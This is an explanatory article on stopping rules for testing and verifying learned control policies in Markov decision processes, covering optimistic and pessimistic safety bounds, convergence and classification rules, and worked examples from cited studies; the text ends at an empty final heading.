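# When to stop testing or verifying a learned policy: stopping rules and what they guarantee

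## What does it mean to verify a learned policy in rounds, and why is a stopping rule needed?

A learned policy is a trained rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each situation. Researchers train such policies to move robots, drive cars and schedule repairs, and people need to know whether a policy behaves safely before they rely on it. Testing a policy means trying it in selected situations and seeing what it does. Verifying it means showing by calculation that it has a stated property. Both usually proceed in rounds, each of which adds some knowledge about the policy. After each round, a person or a program uses a stopping rule to decide whether to continue, and what one may conclude at the end depends heavily on that rule.

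In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot that has to cross a slippery floor without falling into lava. The floor is a seven-by-seven grid of tiles and the robot faces one of four directions, which gives 196 possible situations, or states. When the robot tries to move forward on a slippery tile, it succeeds with probability 3/9. It lands to the left or right of the tile it aimed for with probability 2/9 each, and slides directly left or right with probability 1/9 each.

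A description of this kind is called a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The word "policy" without a qualifier means the simplest kind, which is deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same state) and memoryless (it chooses based only on the present state). Once such a policy fixes the action in every state, only chance determines what happens in the model, and one can calculate the probability of any outcome.

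A safety objective requires the policy, starting from a given state, to avoid unsafe states with probability at least δ. Suppose the robot stands on a slippery tile with lava diagonally ahead to the left. If the policy moves forward, the robot lands in the lava with probability 2/9, so its chance of staying safe is at most 7/9, about 78%, however well it acts afterwards. With δ = 0.75, the policy might still meet the objective. Pranger and colleagues set δ = 1 for this floor, so a single such decision makes the policy fail from that state and from every state that can lead to it.

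### Why testers cannot usually check every decision

With 196 states, one can ask the network for its action in each state and calculate the result directly. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, did this on a larger scale for a policy that schedules repairs on three bridges. The full model has 156,579 states, but Gross's tool started from the initial conditions, followed only the actions the policy chooses, and reached 27,856 of them. In about 51 seconds, it calculated a 3.55% probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20-year horizon under this policy. Gross made up many of the deterioration probabilities, so the figure does not describe real bridges. The exploration needed no stopping rule because it ended when there were no unvisited states left to reach.

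That situation depends on a model with discrete states, a memoryless policy and, above all, a small model. Each bridge has ten possible conditions and four possible treatments, so adding a fourth bridge would multiply the combinations of conditions by ten and the joint actions by four. A simulated skiing game that Pranger and colleagues also tested has about 2.2 million states. Many networks take sensor readings or images as input, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the number of possible inputs in such cases as effectively infinite.

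One way around this is to reason about whole sets of inputs at once, but doing so exactly also takes a lot of computation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies NP-completeness as a main drawback of exact methods. This means, roughly, that the time any known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Testers look at only part of a policy's behaviour, so when they stop affects what they find. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, measured this effect on image classifiers, where finding a fault requires a person to label the image. One network got 1,196 of 10,000 images wrong. The testers started with the images on which the network was least certain and varied only the stopping rule. Labelling until none of the latest 20 images revealed a fault took 23.5% of the labels and found 79% of the faults. Labelling until a 90% confidence interval for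 the fault rate lay wholly below 5% took 60.3% of the labels and found 99%. A classifier takes no actions, so these percentages do not transfer to policies, but policy testers also have to choose between stopping early and finding more faults. Shen and colleagues add that research on choosing tests has mostly assumed a fixed budget and paid comparatively little attention to when to stop.

### The loop, and what a budget counts

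Methods that otherwise have little in common share a loop of four steps: choose where to look, query or run the policy, update what is known, and decide whether to continue. Pranger and colleagues pick the states where the choice of action matters most to safety, ask the policy what it does there, remove the other actions from the model, and recalculate how safe the policy could be at best and at worst. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) compares several robot policies by picking the policy to try next, running it on a randomly drawn task, updating the evidence on which policy is better, and then continuing or stopping.

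These two loops differ in the second step. A query finds which action the policy takes in a given state, while a run executes the policy for a number of steps and records the outcome. If the policy is deterministic, one query settles what it does in that state, but the tester needs an MDP to supply the consequences. A run needs no model because the environment produces the consequences, but it shows only one of the things that could have happened. If a policy fails in one run out of a hundred, 30 runs will contain no failure about 74% of the time. Badithela and colleagues report that roboticists usually judge a policy on 20 to 30 hardware runs.

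The effort per test also differs. On the slippery floor, Pranger and colleagues settled all 196 states with 33 queries, which took about a tenth of a second of the 12-second total. On a physical robot, every run takes time and labour.

A query budget means little without the length of a run, because each step uses up a query. When Pranger and colleagues tested a street-navigation policy with random runs, for comparison, they allowed 2,000 queries and up to 100 steps per run, so the budget could run out after 20 full-length runs. For a drone, they allowed 50,000 queries and at most three steps per run, which is enough for more than 16,000 runs.

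Some methods fall between the two. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) decide whether a policy trained in simulation may replace one that already works safely in production. Both policies choose their actions at random, with known probabilities. Tangri and Calliess collect runs of the old policy only, then weight the costs in each run by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the same actions. Their budget is a number of runs, although nobody runs the new policy until it has passed.

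A budget may also limit computing time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for neural network verifiers in which every task has a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours.

### Five families of stopping rule

Two of the families rely on an upper and a lower bound on the probability of staying safe from a given state. The optimistic estimate is the highest probability that any policy consistent with the decisions seen so far could achieve, and the pessimistic estimate is the lowest. The gap is the difference between the two estimates.

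- A convergence rule stops when the gap is below a threshold ε in every state (in some versions, only in the start state).
- A classification rule stops when the tester has shown, for every state, that the policy meets or misses the safety objective from there.
- A statistical confidence rule stops when the data support a claim about the policy at a confidence level chosen beforehand.
- A no-counterexample rule stops when no place is left in which a counterexample (a state, input or run that violates the required property) could still hide, or when one turns up.
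- A budget rule stops after a number of queries, runs or hours fixed in advance.

In practice, people combine these rules and nearly always include a budget. Pranger and colleagues use the convergence rule and offer a total testing budget as an alternative. Tangri and Calliess stop as soon as the new policy passes, or at a data limit if it never does. The branch-and-bound loop in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) splits a set of inputs into ever smaller parts until it has verified every part, found a valid counterexample, or run out of time. Readers therefore need to know which rule ended the process to understand what "verification finished" means.

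### Four questions to ask of any rule

**Is the result sound?** A method is sound if its guarantee always holds, or holds at least as often as its stated confidence level. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) similarly distinguishes formal guarantees, which rule out every violation within the range they cover, from probabilistic ones, which allow for some. *SMC-ES* (2026), for instance, uses a sampling procedure that either returns counterexamples or supports a conclusion such as "with 95% confidence, the probability of failure is at most 1%". Here 1% is the limit on how often the policy fails on randomly drawn cases, and the 95% confidence level accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

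A sound method can still be uninformative. Liu and colleagues allow a verifier three answers (holds, violated, unknown) and call it sound if the property holds whenever the answer is "holds". A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound by this definition. Ladner and colleagues' competition rules penalize wrong answers much more than uninformative ones, awarding 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. A guarantee can also be sound only relative to a model. If the real floor is more slippery than the 3/9 assumed in the MDP, a correct proof about the MDP may not hold for the robot.

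**Does it cover every state, or only typical runs?** The 33 queries on the slippery floor led to a verdict on all 196 states, 145 safe and 51 unsafe, including states the robot would rarely or never enter. Gross's figure covers only what the bridge policy can reach from its starting conditions. A sample of runs is evidence only about the distribution the tester drew it from, so tests that always start the robot in the same corner reveal little about the opposite corner.

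Verification also differs in how much of a run it covers. Marzari and colleagues separate step-wise verification, which checks whether the policy can pick an unsafe action at a given state, from multi-step verification, which checks whether a whole run can end badly. For the robot, a step-wise property might be that it never moves forward when lava is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off. The robot could satisfy this property in every state and still slip into the lava from the side. Marzari and colleagues point out that small errors can compound, so a policy that is robust at every step may still become unsafe over a long run.

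The loop of Pranger and colleagues is certain to end because the MDP has finitely many states. In the worst case, the tester queries all of them, which leaves no choice open and makes the optimistic and pessimistic estimates coincide. This guarantee may be of little practical use, since a finite number of steps can still take years. Other rules don't guarantee an end. Shen and colleagues tried a rule that would stop once faults made up less than 5% of all images labelled so far. Because faults made up 12% of the whole collection, the rule never triggered and labelling continued to the last image. Tangri and Calliess need their data limit because an unsafe policy should never pass, so the loop could otherwise run forever.

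**Is the result valid if someone interrupts the loop?** People stop early because money runs out or because the results already look good, and the second reason is more dangerous. Badithela and colleagues note that letting testers stop when they like raises the false positive rate unless the statistics correct for it. Their method makes this correction, so an interrupted test still gives a partial ranking, and the probability that the ranking contains an error stays below the chosen limit. Tangri and Calliess similarly allow early stopping by using a bound that holds at every sample size at once.

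The pessimistic estimate remains valid if testing stops early, but for a different reason. It assumes the most dangerous action wherever the tester has not yet queried the policy, so a state that passes after two rounds would also have passed after twenty. By contrast, if branch-and-bound runs out of time with even one part of the input set unresolved, the property as a whole remains undecided, and the verifier scores zero under the competition rules, as it would if it had crashed.

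## How do optimistic and pessimistic estimates close in on a policy's safety?

A tester who has queried a policy in only a few states still knows that in every other state it must take one of the actions the MDP allows. Pranger and colleagues use this to calculate optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the policy's safety for every state. Each query rules out some possible behaviour, so the two estimates move closer together as testing continues.

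### The two estimates

Let safe(π, s) be the probability that a policy π stays safe when it starts in state s. One can require safety for a limited number of steps or without limit. Pranger and colleagues used 200 steps for the skiing game and no limit for the slippery floor. In symbols, the two estimates are:

e_opt(s) = max over π of safe(π, s)

e_pes(s) = min over π of safe(π, s)

The optimistic and pessimistic estimates are the highest and lowest probabilities of staying safe among all policies that the current model allows. Before the first query, the model allows every policy, including one that drives the robot straight into the lava. The policy under test is among the allowed policies, so its true probability of staying safe lies between the two estimates.

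Nobody has to try the policies one at a time. With seven actions in each of the 196 states of the slippery floor, there are 7 to the power of 196 policies, a number with 166 digits. A program called a model checker works through the states instead. It gives every unsafe state the value 0, values an action by averaging over the states it can lead to, and values a state by its best action:

e_opt(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × e_opt(s′)

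e_opt(s) = max over a of e_opt(s, a)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For the pessimistic estimate, the program takes the worst action in each state. If there is a step limit, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, so the calculation also covers policies whose choice in a state changes over time. These extra policies can only widen the bounds, so the bounds remain valid.

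In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on one such program, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) point out that many calculations of this kind give a result for every state, even if the user only wants the one for the start state. So the tester of the slippery floor gets bounds for all 196 states at once.

### The loop, line by line

The tester supplies the MDP, the policy, a safety objective with its limit δ, a threshold ε for the gap, and the number m of states to query per round. Every state starts as undetermined. Each round has six steps.

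1. Calculate both estimates for every state of the current model.
2. Move each undetermined state to the safe set if e_pes(s) ≥ δ, or to the failure set if e_opt(s) < δ. A state that meets neither condition stays undetermined.
3. Stop if max over s of (e_opt(s) − e_pes(s)) < ε.
4. Rank the states by how much the choice of action matters there, and take the m highest.
5. Query the policy in those m states.
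6. In each of them, delete the actions that the policy did not choose, and return to step 1.

At the end, the tester has a safe set, a failure set and both estimates for every state. Step 3 does not use δ, so the loop can stop while some states are still undetermined.

A state counts as a failure only if its optimistic estimate is strictly below δ, because a state whose estimate equals δ can still meet the objective. The pseudocode of Pranger and colleagues uses this condition, e_opt(s) < δ, but their accompanying explanation uses ≤. On the slippery floor, where δ = 1, the ≤ version would count every state as a failure, since no probability exceeds 1.

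Step 4 relies on the importance rank, the largest difference that the choice of action in a state makes to the optimistic estimate:

rank(s) = max over a, a′ of (e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′))

Both actions must still be in the model. Step 6 deletes an action by setting all its transition probabilities to 0, which would also make its optimistic estimate 0. If deleted actions still counted, a state in which the policy had already chosen a perfectly safe action would get a rank of 1, the highest possible, and the tester would keep querying that state.

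### An example with three states

Suppose a policy makes two decisions per run, and the run ends after the second. In s0, action a leads to s1 and action b leads to s2. In s1, action c is safe and action d fails with probability 0.5. In s2, action e fails with probability 0.02 and action f with probability 0.10. The tester sets δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05 and makes one query per round.

At the start, s1 has an optimistic estimate of 1 (from c) and a pessimistic estimate of 0.5 (from d). For s2, the estimates are 0.98 and 0.90. From s0, the policy would do best by taking a and then c, which is always safe, and worst by taking a and then d, which is safe half the time. None of the three states meets either condition in step 2.

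The rank of s1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the rank of s2 is 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. The rank of s0 is only 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, because the policy can still do well after either action. The tester queries s1 first because it has the highest rank.

| Point in the test | s0: estimates (rank) | s1: estimates (rank) | s2: estimates (rank) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any query | 0.50 to 1 (0.02) | 0.50 to 1 (0.50) | 0.90 to 0.98 (0.08) | 0.50 |
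| Policy chooses c in s1 | 0.90 to 1 (0.02) | 1 (0) | 0.90 to 0.98 (0.08) | 0.10 |
| Policy then chooses e in s2 | 0.98 to 1 (0.02) | 1 (0) | 0.98 (0) | 0.02 |

When the policy chooses c, the tester deletes d. The worst course from s0 is now b followed by f, so the pessimistic estimate there rises to 0.90. The largest gap, 0.10, is still too big, and s2 has the highest rank. The policy chooses e there, and the worst course from s0 becomes b followed by e, which is safe with probability 0.98. The largest gap falls to 0.02, and the loop stops with all three states in the safe set. The tester never asked what the policy does in s0, because the policy meets the objective from there whichever action it takes.

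Suppose the policy chooses d in s1. Both estimates for s1 become 0.5, so s1 joins the failure set. Action a in s0 now leads to a state that is safe only half the time, while b can still lead to safety with probability 0.98. The rank of s0 rises from 0.02 to 0.48, and the tester queries it next. If the policy chooses a, s0 fails as well. If it chooses b, whether s0 fails depends on what the policy does in s2. The tester has to query s2 in either case because its gap of 0.08 exceeds ε.

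The search has moved one step back from the hazard. In a larger model, it can continue back through the states that lead to the hazard. Pranger and colleagues suggest using this for debugging, since the failure set grows outward from a hazard until it contains every state from which the policy behaves unsafely.

The tester could also have set m = 2 and queried s1 and s2 together, which would have saved a recalculation when the policy was safe. With m = 3, the tester would have queried s0 unnecessarily as well. A larger m means fewer recalculations, but the tester can't use answers from a batch to rank the other states in it. Pranger and colleagues used m = 10 for the slippery floor and m = 500 for the drone, whose model has 25,517 states.

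### What the importance rank measures

A state's rank is the harm one bad decision there would do if everything after it went as well as possible. That is why s0 starts with a low rank even though its gap is 0.5, as large as s1's. The danger from s0 comes from what the policy might do later, in s1. Querying s0 first would leave the gap in s1 unchanged, whatever the policy chose in s0.

In *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains*, Češka, Jansen and colleagues (2019) wanted to sort large families of Markov chains into those that meet a requirement and those that do not. A Markov chain is a model in which chance alone determines each step. The paper calls a state important if its gap is large compared with the start state's gap. By this measure, s0 and s1 would tie at the beginning. Češka and colleagues had no policy to query and used the measure to decide how to divide a family, so it did not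 have to identify the most useful question.

The idea of comparing a state's best and worst actions is older. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained program advise another that was still learning, but only a limited number of times. One of their strategies saved the advice for states with a large difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, which are learned estimates of the total reward that follows from each action. They credit this measure to an earlier researcher, Clouse, and explain it by comparison with games, where any move will do at some moments but a single move can decide the result at others. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes the HIGHLIGHTS method, which uses the same difference to choose scenes for a summary of a policy's behaviour.

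Q-values come from training and may be inaccurate, especially in situations that rarely came up. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) ranks decisions without them, using statistics from runs of the policy and slightly altered versions of it. Pranger and colleagues calculate the rank from the MDP, which avoids learning and sampling errors but requires a model. The estimates in their loop are valid whatever order the tester queries in, so with a good model, a poor ranking would mostly waste queries, and the tester would still reach correct verdicts.

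A low rank does not make a state safe. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses closely related calculations to explain the decisions of a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions while a policy runs. The paper defines a state as safe if every action keeps the risk of a later violation within a chosen limit, critical if only some actions do, and dangerous if none does. It calculates an action's risk by assuming that the safest available actions follow it.

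With a limit of 0.05, s0 in the example is "safe" by this definition from the start, because the risk is 0 after a and 0.02 after b, but its pessimistic estimate is initially 0.5. Both results hold because a shield would block d in s1, whereas a tester has to allow for the policy choosing it. Someone who reads "safe" in the output of such a tool therefore needs to know which calculation produced it.

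### Why the estimates can only tighten

The example has two actions in each of three states, so it starts with eight possible policies. After the policy chooses c in s1, four remain, and after it chooses e in s2, two remain. Removing policies from a set cannot raise the maximum over the set or lower the minimum. So in every state, the optimistic estimate never rises from one round to the next, and the pessimistic estimate never falls. A state that has joined the safe set or the failure set therefore never has to leave it. The ranks can rise or fall, as they did in s0.

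The true value stays between the estimates because the tester never deletes an action that the policy takes. This depends on the policy being deterministic and memoryless, so that one query shows the action it always takes in a state. Suppose a policy chose c in s1 only four times out of five, and d otherwise. Its true probability of staying safe there would be 0.90, below δ. But a single query would probably return c, and the tester would then delete d and add s1 to the safe set with an estimate of 1. Pranger and colleagues limit their method to deterministic policies and leave random ones to future work.

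Češka and colleagues use the same reasoning about smaller sets. If the lowest failure probability in a family is too high, every member fails, and if the highest is acceptable, every member passes. When the acceptable limit lies between the two, they split the family in two and examine both parts. A policy tester has an easier task, because the tester can learn from a query which part contains the policy and discard the other.

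### Why the loop must end

At worst, the tester queries every state, which takes at most 20 rounds on the slippery floor with ten new states per round. Every state then has exactly one action left, so the MDP has become a Markov chain. Only the policy under test remains, so the maximum and minimum are equal and the largest gap is 0, which is below any positive ε. The threshold must be positive because the strict inequality in step 3 could never hold with ε = 0.

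*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) starts where this proof ends. Like Gross's study of the bridges, it verifies only the Markov chain that the trained policy produces, so there is never a gap between optimistic and pessimistic estimates to close. According to the paper, this is much more tractable than analysing the full MDP with all its choices. The loop of Pranger and colleagues instead analyses the MDP with all its remaining choices in every round. It saves queries, so it makes most sense when querying the policy takes a lot of resources and the model is of manageable size.

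The proof also assumes that the tester will query any state if necessary. On the slippery floor, Pranger and colleagues did not query states with a rank close to 0. They still obtained a verdict on every state, but in other models skipping such states could leave the loop stuck, because a state with a small rank can have a very large gap.

Suppose a robot in some state can either leave safely or wait, with a 1% risk of failure for each step it waits. Waiting once and then leaving is safe with probability 0.99, so the state's rank is 0.01. But a deterministic, memoryless policy that waits once will wait every time it is in that state. Without a step limit, it is certain to fail eventually, so the pessimistic estimate is 0 and the gap is 1. A tester who doesn't query this state because its rank is low can't close the gap or satisfy the stopping test.

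Ranks of exactly 0 are not a problem when the objective is to stay safe without a step limit. If no remaining choice in any state lowers the optimistic estimate, every remaining policy achieves that estimate, so the gap has already closed.

### From safety to expected reward

A policy can be safe and still do its job badly. To test performance, Pranger and colleagues replace the probability of staying safe with the expected reward, the total reward the policy collects on average. The optimistic estimate becomes the highest expected reward any remaining policy could achieve, and the pessimistic estimate becomes the lowest. The tester replaces δ with the lowest acceptable expected reward and measures ε in units of reward. The ranking, queries and deletions work as before.

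First Orchard, a children's board game that Volk and colleagues use as their running example, illustrates such bounds. Players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. They have a choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them pick any fruit. Volk and colleagues calculated that a game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, depending on the players' strategy. The gap for a policy that plays this game is therefore 1.46 rounds before anyone has queried it. A tester who set ε to two rounds could stop immediately, but one who set it to half a round would have to start querying the policy.

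The limit can strongly affect how quickly bounds on expected values lead to a verdict. Češka and colleagues applied their bounds to 1,048,576 possible controllers for a maze, whose expected times to the goal ranged from about 9.8 to 9,800. Sorting them all by whether the expected time was at most 10 took 189 rounds and 5 seconds. With a limit of 30, it took 55,875 rounds and about ten minutes. Only four controllers met the stricter limit, so the program could often use the bounds to reject a large group at once. With the looser limit, 18,188 controllers passed, and the program had to divide the controllers into many more groups to separate those that passed from the rest.

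Expected total reward, unlike a probability, can be infinite. For their street-navigation test, Pranger and colleagues modelled part of Barcelona with 426 states. The policy received a reward of 1 for reaching the Sagrada Família and lost 0.01 with every step. Without a step limit, the losses of a policy that drives in circles grow forever. Češka and colleagues avoid this by defining expected reward only for policies that reach the goal with probability 1. A tester cannot assume this of a policy under test, and the pessimistic estimate covers the worst policies that the model still allows, including those that go in circles. A step limit solves the problem by bounding the loss. The Barcelona task allowed 100 steps, so a policy could lose at most 1.

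For expected reward, ranks of 0 everywhere don't show that the gap between the estimates has closed, so a tester has to check the gap itself. In the Barcelona model, standing still for one step lowers the expected reward by 0.01 if the policy drives perfectly afterwards, so it adds only 0.01 to the rank. If the model had no step penalty and no step limit, standing still would not appear to lower the reward, since the policy could always set off later. A state where the only choice was between standing still and driving on to a guaranteed arrival would then have a rank of 0. Yet a memoryless policy that stood still there would never arrive, and would earn 0 even though the optimistic estimate was 1.

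## What is proved when the two estimates agree within a threshold in every state?

When the convergence rule ends the loop, the tester has two numbers for every state in the model. The policy's true probability of staying safe lies between them, and they differ by less than ε:

e_pes(s) ≤ safe(π, s) ≤ e_opt(s), and e_opt(s) − e_pes(s) < ε, for every state s

When the two estimates agree within ε in every state, the tester knows the policy's safety to within ε in each one, including states never queried. This bound is calculated from the model, so it has no confidence level. Pranger and colleagues used ε = 0.05 throughout their experiments, so at the end they knew the policy's safety in every state to within five percentage points.

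### What ε measures

The threshold ε limits the width of the interval. It is neither the chance that the result is wrong nor the failure rate the tester will accept. In *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) use ε in the same way for bounds on the probability of reaching a target. They add that someone who only wants a single number within ε of the truth can stop earlier, once the gap falls below 2ε, and take the midpoint.

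Whether 0.05 is narrow enough depends on how rare the failures are. An interval from 0.96 to 1 meets this threshold, but the policy might fail in one run out of 25 or never. *STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that calculates bounds for very large or infinite models. In one test, a simulated robot's probability of completing its task in time was between 0.000146 and 0.000168. ε was set to 0.001, so an interval from 0 to 0.0009 would also have met the threshold, without showing whether the robot could succeed at all.

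A relative threshold avoids this problem. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) describes a method that stops when the gap is small compared with the lower bound. For a safety objective, the tester should apply this criterion to the probability of failure, because safety probabilities are usually close to 1 and dividing the gap by a number close to 1 hardly changes it.

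### Why agreement is not yet a verdict

In the three-state example, suppose the tester sets δ to 0.99 instead of 0.95 and keeps ε at 0.05. The policy again chooses c in s1 and e in s2. After these two queries, s1 is in the safe set and s2, at 0.98, is in the failure set. For s0, the estimates are 0.98 and 1. The gap of 0.02 is below ε, so the loop stops, but s0 is still undetermined because 0.99 lies between the estimates. One more query, in s0, would settle it. If the policy chooses a, it is certain to stay safe, and if it chooses b, it misses the objective by one percentage point.

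Pranger and colleagues explain their stopping test by saying that further restrictions "would only marginally change the testing results". The estimates can change only by less than ε, but a change that small can still determine whether a state is judged safe or unsafe. Pranger and colleagues also state that the method divides the states into safe and unsafe regions when it converges. The stopping test does not guarantee this, although it did happen on the slippery floor, where no state remained undetermined.

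When the two estimates differ by less than ε in every state, the pessimistic estimate is less than ε below the true value, and the optimistic estimate is less than ε above it. A state whose true value is at least δ + ε therefore has a pessimistic estimate above δ, which puts it in the safe set. A state whose true value is at most δ − ε has an optimistic estimate below δ, which puts it in the failure set. If any states remain undetermined, their true values are within ε of δ.

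With δ = 1, as on the slippery floor, no true value can be as high as δ + ε, so convergence could not guarantee a safe verdict in any state. The loop could have stopped with estimates of 0.96 and 1 in states where the policy was perfectly safe, without giving any of them a safe verdict. This did not happen, probably because a single slip into adjacent lava has a probability of at least 1/9, more than twice ε, so states with any remaining danger tend to have wide gaps between the two estimates. For the drone, Pranger and colleagues set δ = 0.95, so convergence guaranteed a safe verdict only where the policy was certain to stay safe.

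### How safe, or safe enough?

The classification rule stops when every state has a verdict, regardless of the width of the gap, so it can stop earlier or later than the convergence rule. The table shows what happens in the three-state example with ε = 0.05 if the tester queries the states in order of importance rank and the policy chooses c in s1 and e in s2.

| δ | Queries until every state has a verdict | Queries until every gap is below ε | s0 when the gaps are below ε |
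|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 2 | safe |
| 0.95 | 2 | 2 | safe |
| 0.99 | 3 | 2 | undetermined |

With δ = 0.85, one query raises every pessimistic estimate to at least 0.90, so all three states pass even though the largest gap is still 0.10. With δ = 0.99, the tester needs a third query even though every gap is already below ε after two.

The convergence rule suits someone who wants to know how safe a policy is, for instance to compare it with another policy or because nobody has yet decided what risk is acceptable. The classification rule suits someone who has already chosen δ and wants to know whether the policy is safe enough. If a regulator later raises δ from 0.85 to 0.95, the tester in the example has to resume testing, because s0 and s2 passed the classification rule with a pessimistic estimate of only 0.90. The convergence rule's intervals, which are narrower than ε, can still be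 used for any δ outside them.

Neupane and colleagues combine both rules in one loop and apply them to the start state. If the user asks whether a probability meets a limit, the loop can stop as soon as the limit lies outside the bounds. It also stops when the gap is below ε, or after a maximum number of rounds. One of their models describes a genetic switch that may flip by mistake within one cell cycle. The first round gave bounds of 0 and 0.70 on the probability of this error, and the last gave 0.0131 and 0.0136. With the final bounds, a designer who tolerates a 2% error rate can accept the switch, but one whose limit is 1.35% cannot decide.

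A program that checks a limit should report such a case as unknown or continue with a smaller ε. Hartmanns found in 2021 that the model checkers PRISM, Storm and mcsta did not appear to check for such cases. They may therefore give a definite answer when the case is undecided.

Like the convergence rule, the classification rule stops at the latest when the tester has queried every state. But states close to δ can take many queries to settle, and if the answers are noisy, the queries may never end. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, for measurements such as the quality of a silicon ingot at different points. The natural strategy of measuring wherever it is least clear whether the quality is above the limit keeps returning to points almost exactly at the limit, because they stay unclear, and neglects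 the rest of the ingot.

Ishibashi and colleagues solve this by allowing a margin around the limit and putting points within it in a third group. They stop when the estimated chances of misplacing each point add up to a small enough total. They prove that all three groups are then correct with a chosen probability, provided their statistical model of the measurements holds.

A policy tester can use the same idea without the statistics and stop when every state either is in the safe set or the failure set, or has a gap below ε. States that meet only the last condition are borderline, and the tester can decide whether to query them further. With the same order of queries, this combined rule never stops later than either the convergence rule or the classification rule would alone.

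The choice of rule also affects which query is most useful. With δ = 0.99, s2 fails from the start because even its optimistic estimate is only 0.98. A tester who only wants verdicts could therefore finish in two queries, s1 and then s0. The importance rank does not depend on δ and puts s2 ahead of s0. The tester cannot always skip failed states, though, because a failed state's exact value may determine whether the states that lead to it pass.

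### Every state, or only the start state?

Brázdil and colleagues stop when the two estimates differ by less than ε in the start state, even if they differ by more elsewhere. Their algorithms look for the best result any policy could achieve, rather than querying a given policy. They concentrate on the parts of the model that matter from the start state, so they can sometimes obtain tight bounds after constructing only a small fraction of the model.

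The gap between the two estimates can be small in the start state even if the tester knows nothing about some other states. If no policy can reach a state with a probability above 0.04, that state adds at most 0.04 to the gap at the start. With ε = 0.05, the loop may then stop even if the tester doesn't know what the policy does there. This is acceptable for a delivery robot that always starts from the same dock, if the operator only wants to know how often a trip ends badly.

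Developers need results for individual states if a person may put the robot down anywhere, if the policy takes over from another controller mid-task, or if they want to find and repair faults. Pranger and colleagues tested two policies on the slippery floor. The policy with 51 unsafe states had begun every training run in the same state. The other had begun its training runs in states drawn at random from the whole floor, and it behaved safely in every state where safety was possible. Testing a single start state could not have revealed this difference across the floor.

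Some questions about the start state also require results for other states. For their robot, Neupane and colleagues calculated the probability of reaching the far corner while always remaining at least 50% likely to contact the base station within seven time units. To calculate this, a program must first determine which states meet the 50% condition. Hartmanns therefore changes the stopping test to cover all states when one probability requirement may contain another.

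### Why low ranks cannot replace the gap test

A low importance rank in every state means that no single decision matters much, but it isn't enough reason to stop testing, because small risks can add up. Imagine a corridor of 20 steps, each with a safe action and an action that carries a 1% risk of failure. The best policy always takes the safe action, and a single risky action lowers its chance of staying safe from 1 to 0.99, so every state has a rank of 0.01. A policy that takes the risky action at every step stays safe with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so the gap at the first step is about 0.18.

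A tester who stopped when no rank exceeded 0.05 would never query this policy. The convergence rule with ε = 0.05 would require 15 queries if every answer was the safe action, because the gap at the first step falls below 0.05 only once five or fewer steps remain unqueried.

The relationship between rank and gap can be derived in a few lines. Take the worst policy that the model still allows, and let b be the action it chooses in state s. Adding and subtracting the optimistic estimate for b splits the gap into two parts:

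gap(s) = [e_opt(s) − e_opt(s, b)] + [e_opt(s, b) − e_pes(s)]

The first part is the loss from choosing b once and acting as well as possible afterwards. It cannot exceed the rank of s, and it is 0 if the tester has already queried s, because only one action remains there. The second part is the average gap in the next state:

e_opt(s, b) − e_pes(s) = sum over s′ of P(s, b, s′) × gap(s′)

One can split the gap in the next state in the same way, and continue until the run ends. All that remains is the sum of the losses along the way:

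gap(s) ≤ expected visits to unqueried states × largest rank

The visits counted are the ones the worst policy makes when it starts in s. In the corridor, it makes about 18.2 visits on average, because some runs fail before the last step. Multiplying by 0.01 gives 0.182, which is exactly the gap in this case. The derivation is a version of the performance-difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning that *Beyond No Regret* (2021) proves for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

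If a run has at most n steps, the worst policy makes at most n visits, so ranks below ε/n guarantee a gap below ε. With a step limit, a state's rank can change with the number of steps remaining, and the largest of these ranks must be below ε/n. For the skiing game, with 200 steps and ε = 0.05, every rank would have to be below 0.00025. The loop already calculates the gaps, so it is simpler to test them directly.

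Without a step limit, the number of visits can be very large. In the earlier example of a robot that could leave safely or wait at a 1% risk per step, the rank was 0.01 and the gap was 1. A policy that always waits visits the state 100 times on average before it fails, so the gap is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

For goals that the policy must reach, even ranks of 0 do not guarantee a small gap. In the earlier case, the policy could stand still without penalty or drive on to a guaranteed arrival, and the rank was 0 while the gap was 1. The derivation fails there because the run never ends, and each step of standing still passes the whole gap on to the next visit. With a deadline, the derivation holds again, because when just enough time remains to arrive, the policy has to drive on or miss the goal, so the rank is 1.

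### What the proof takes for granted

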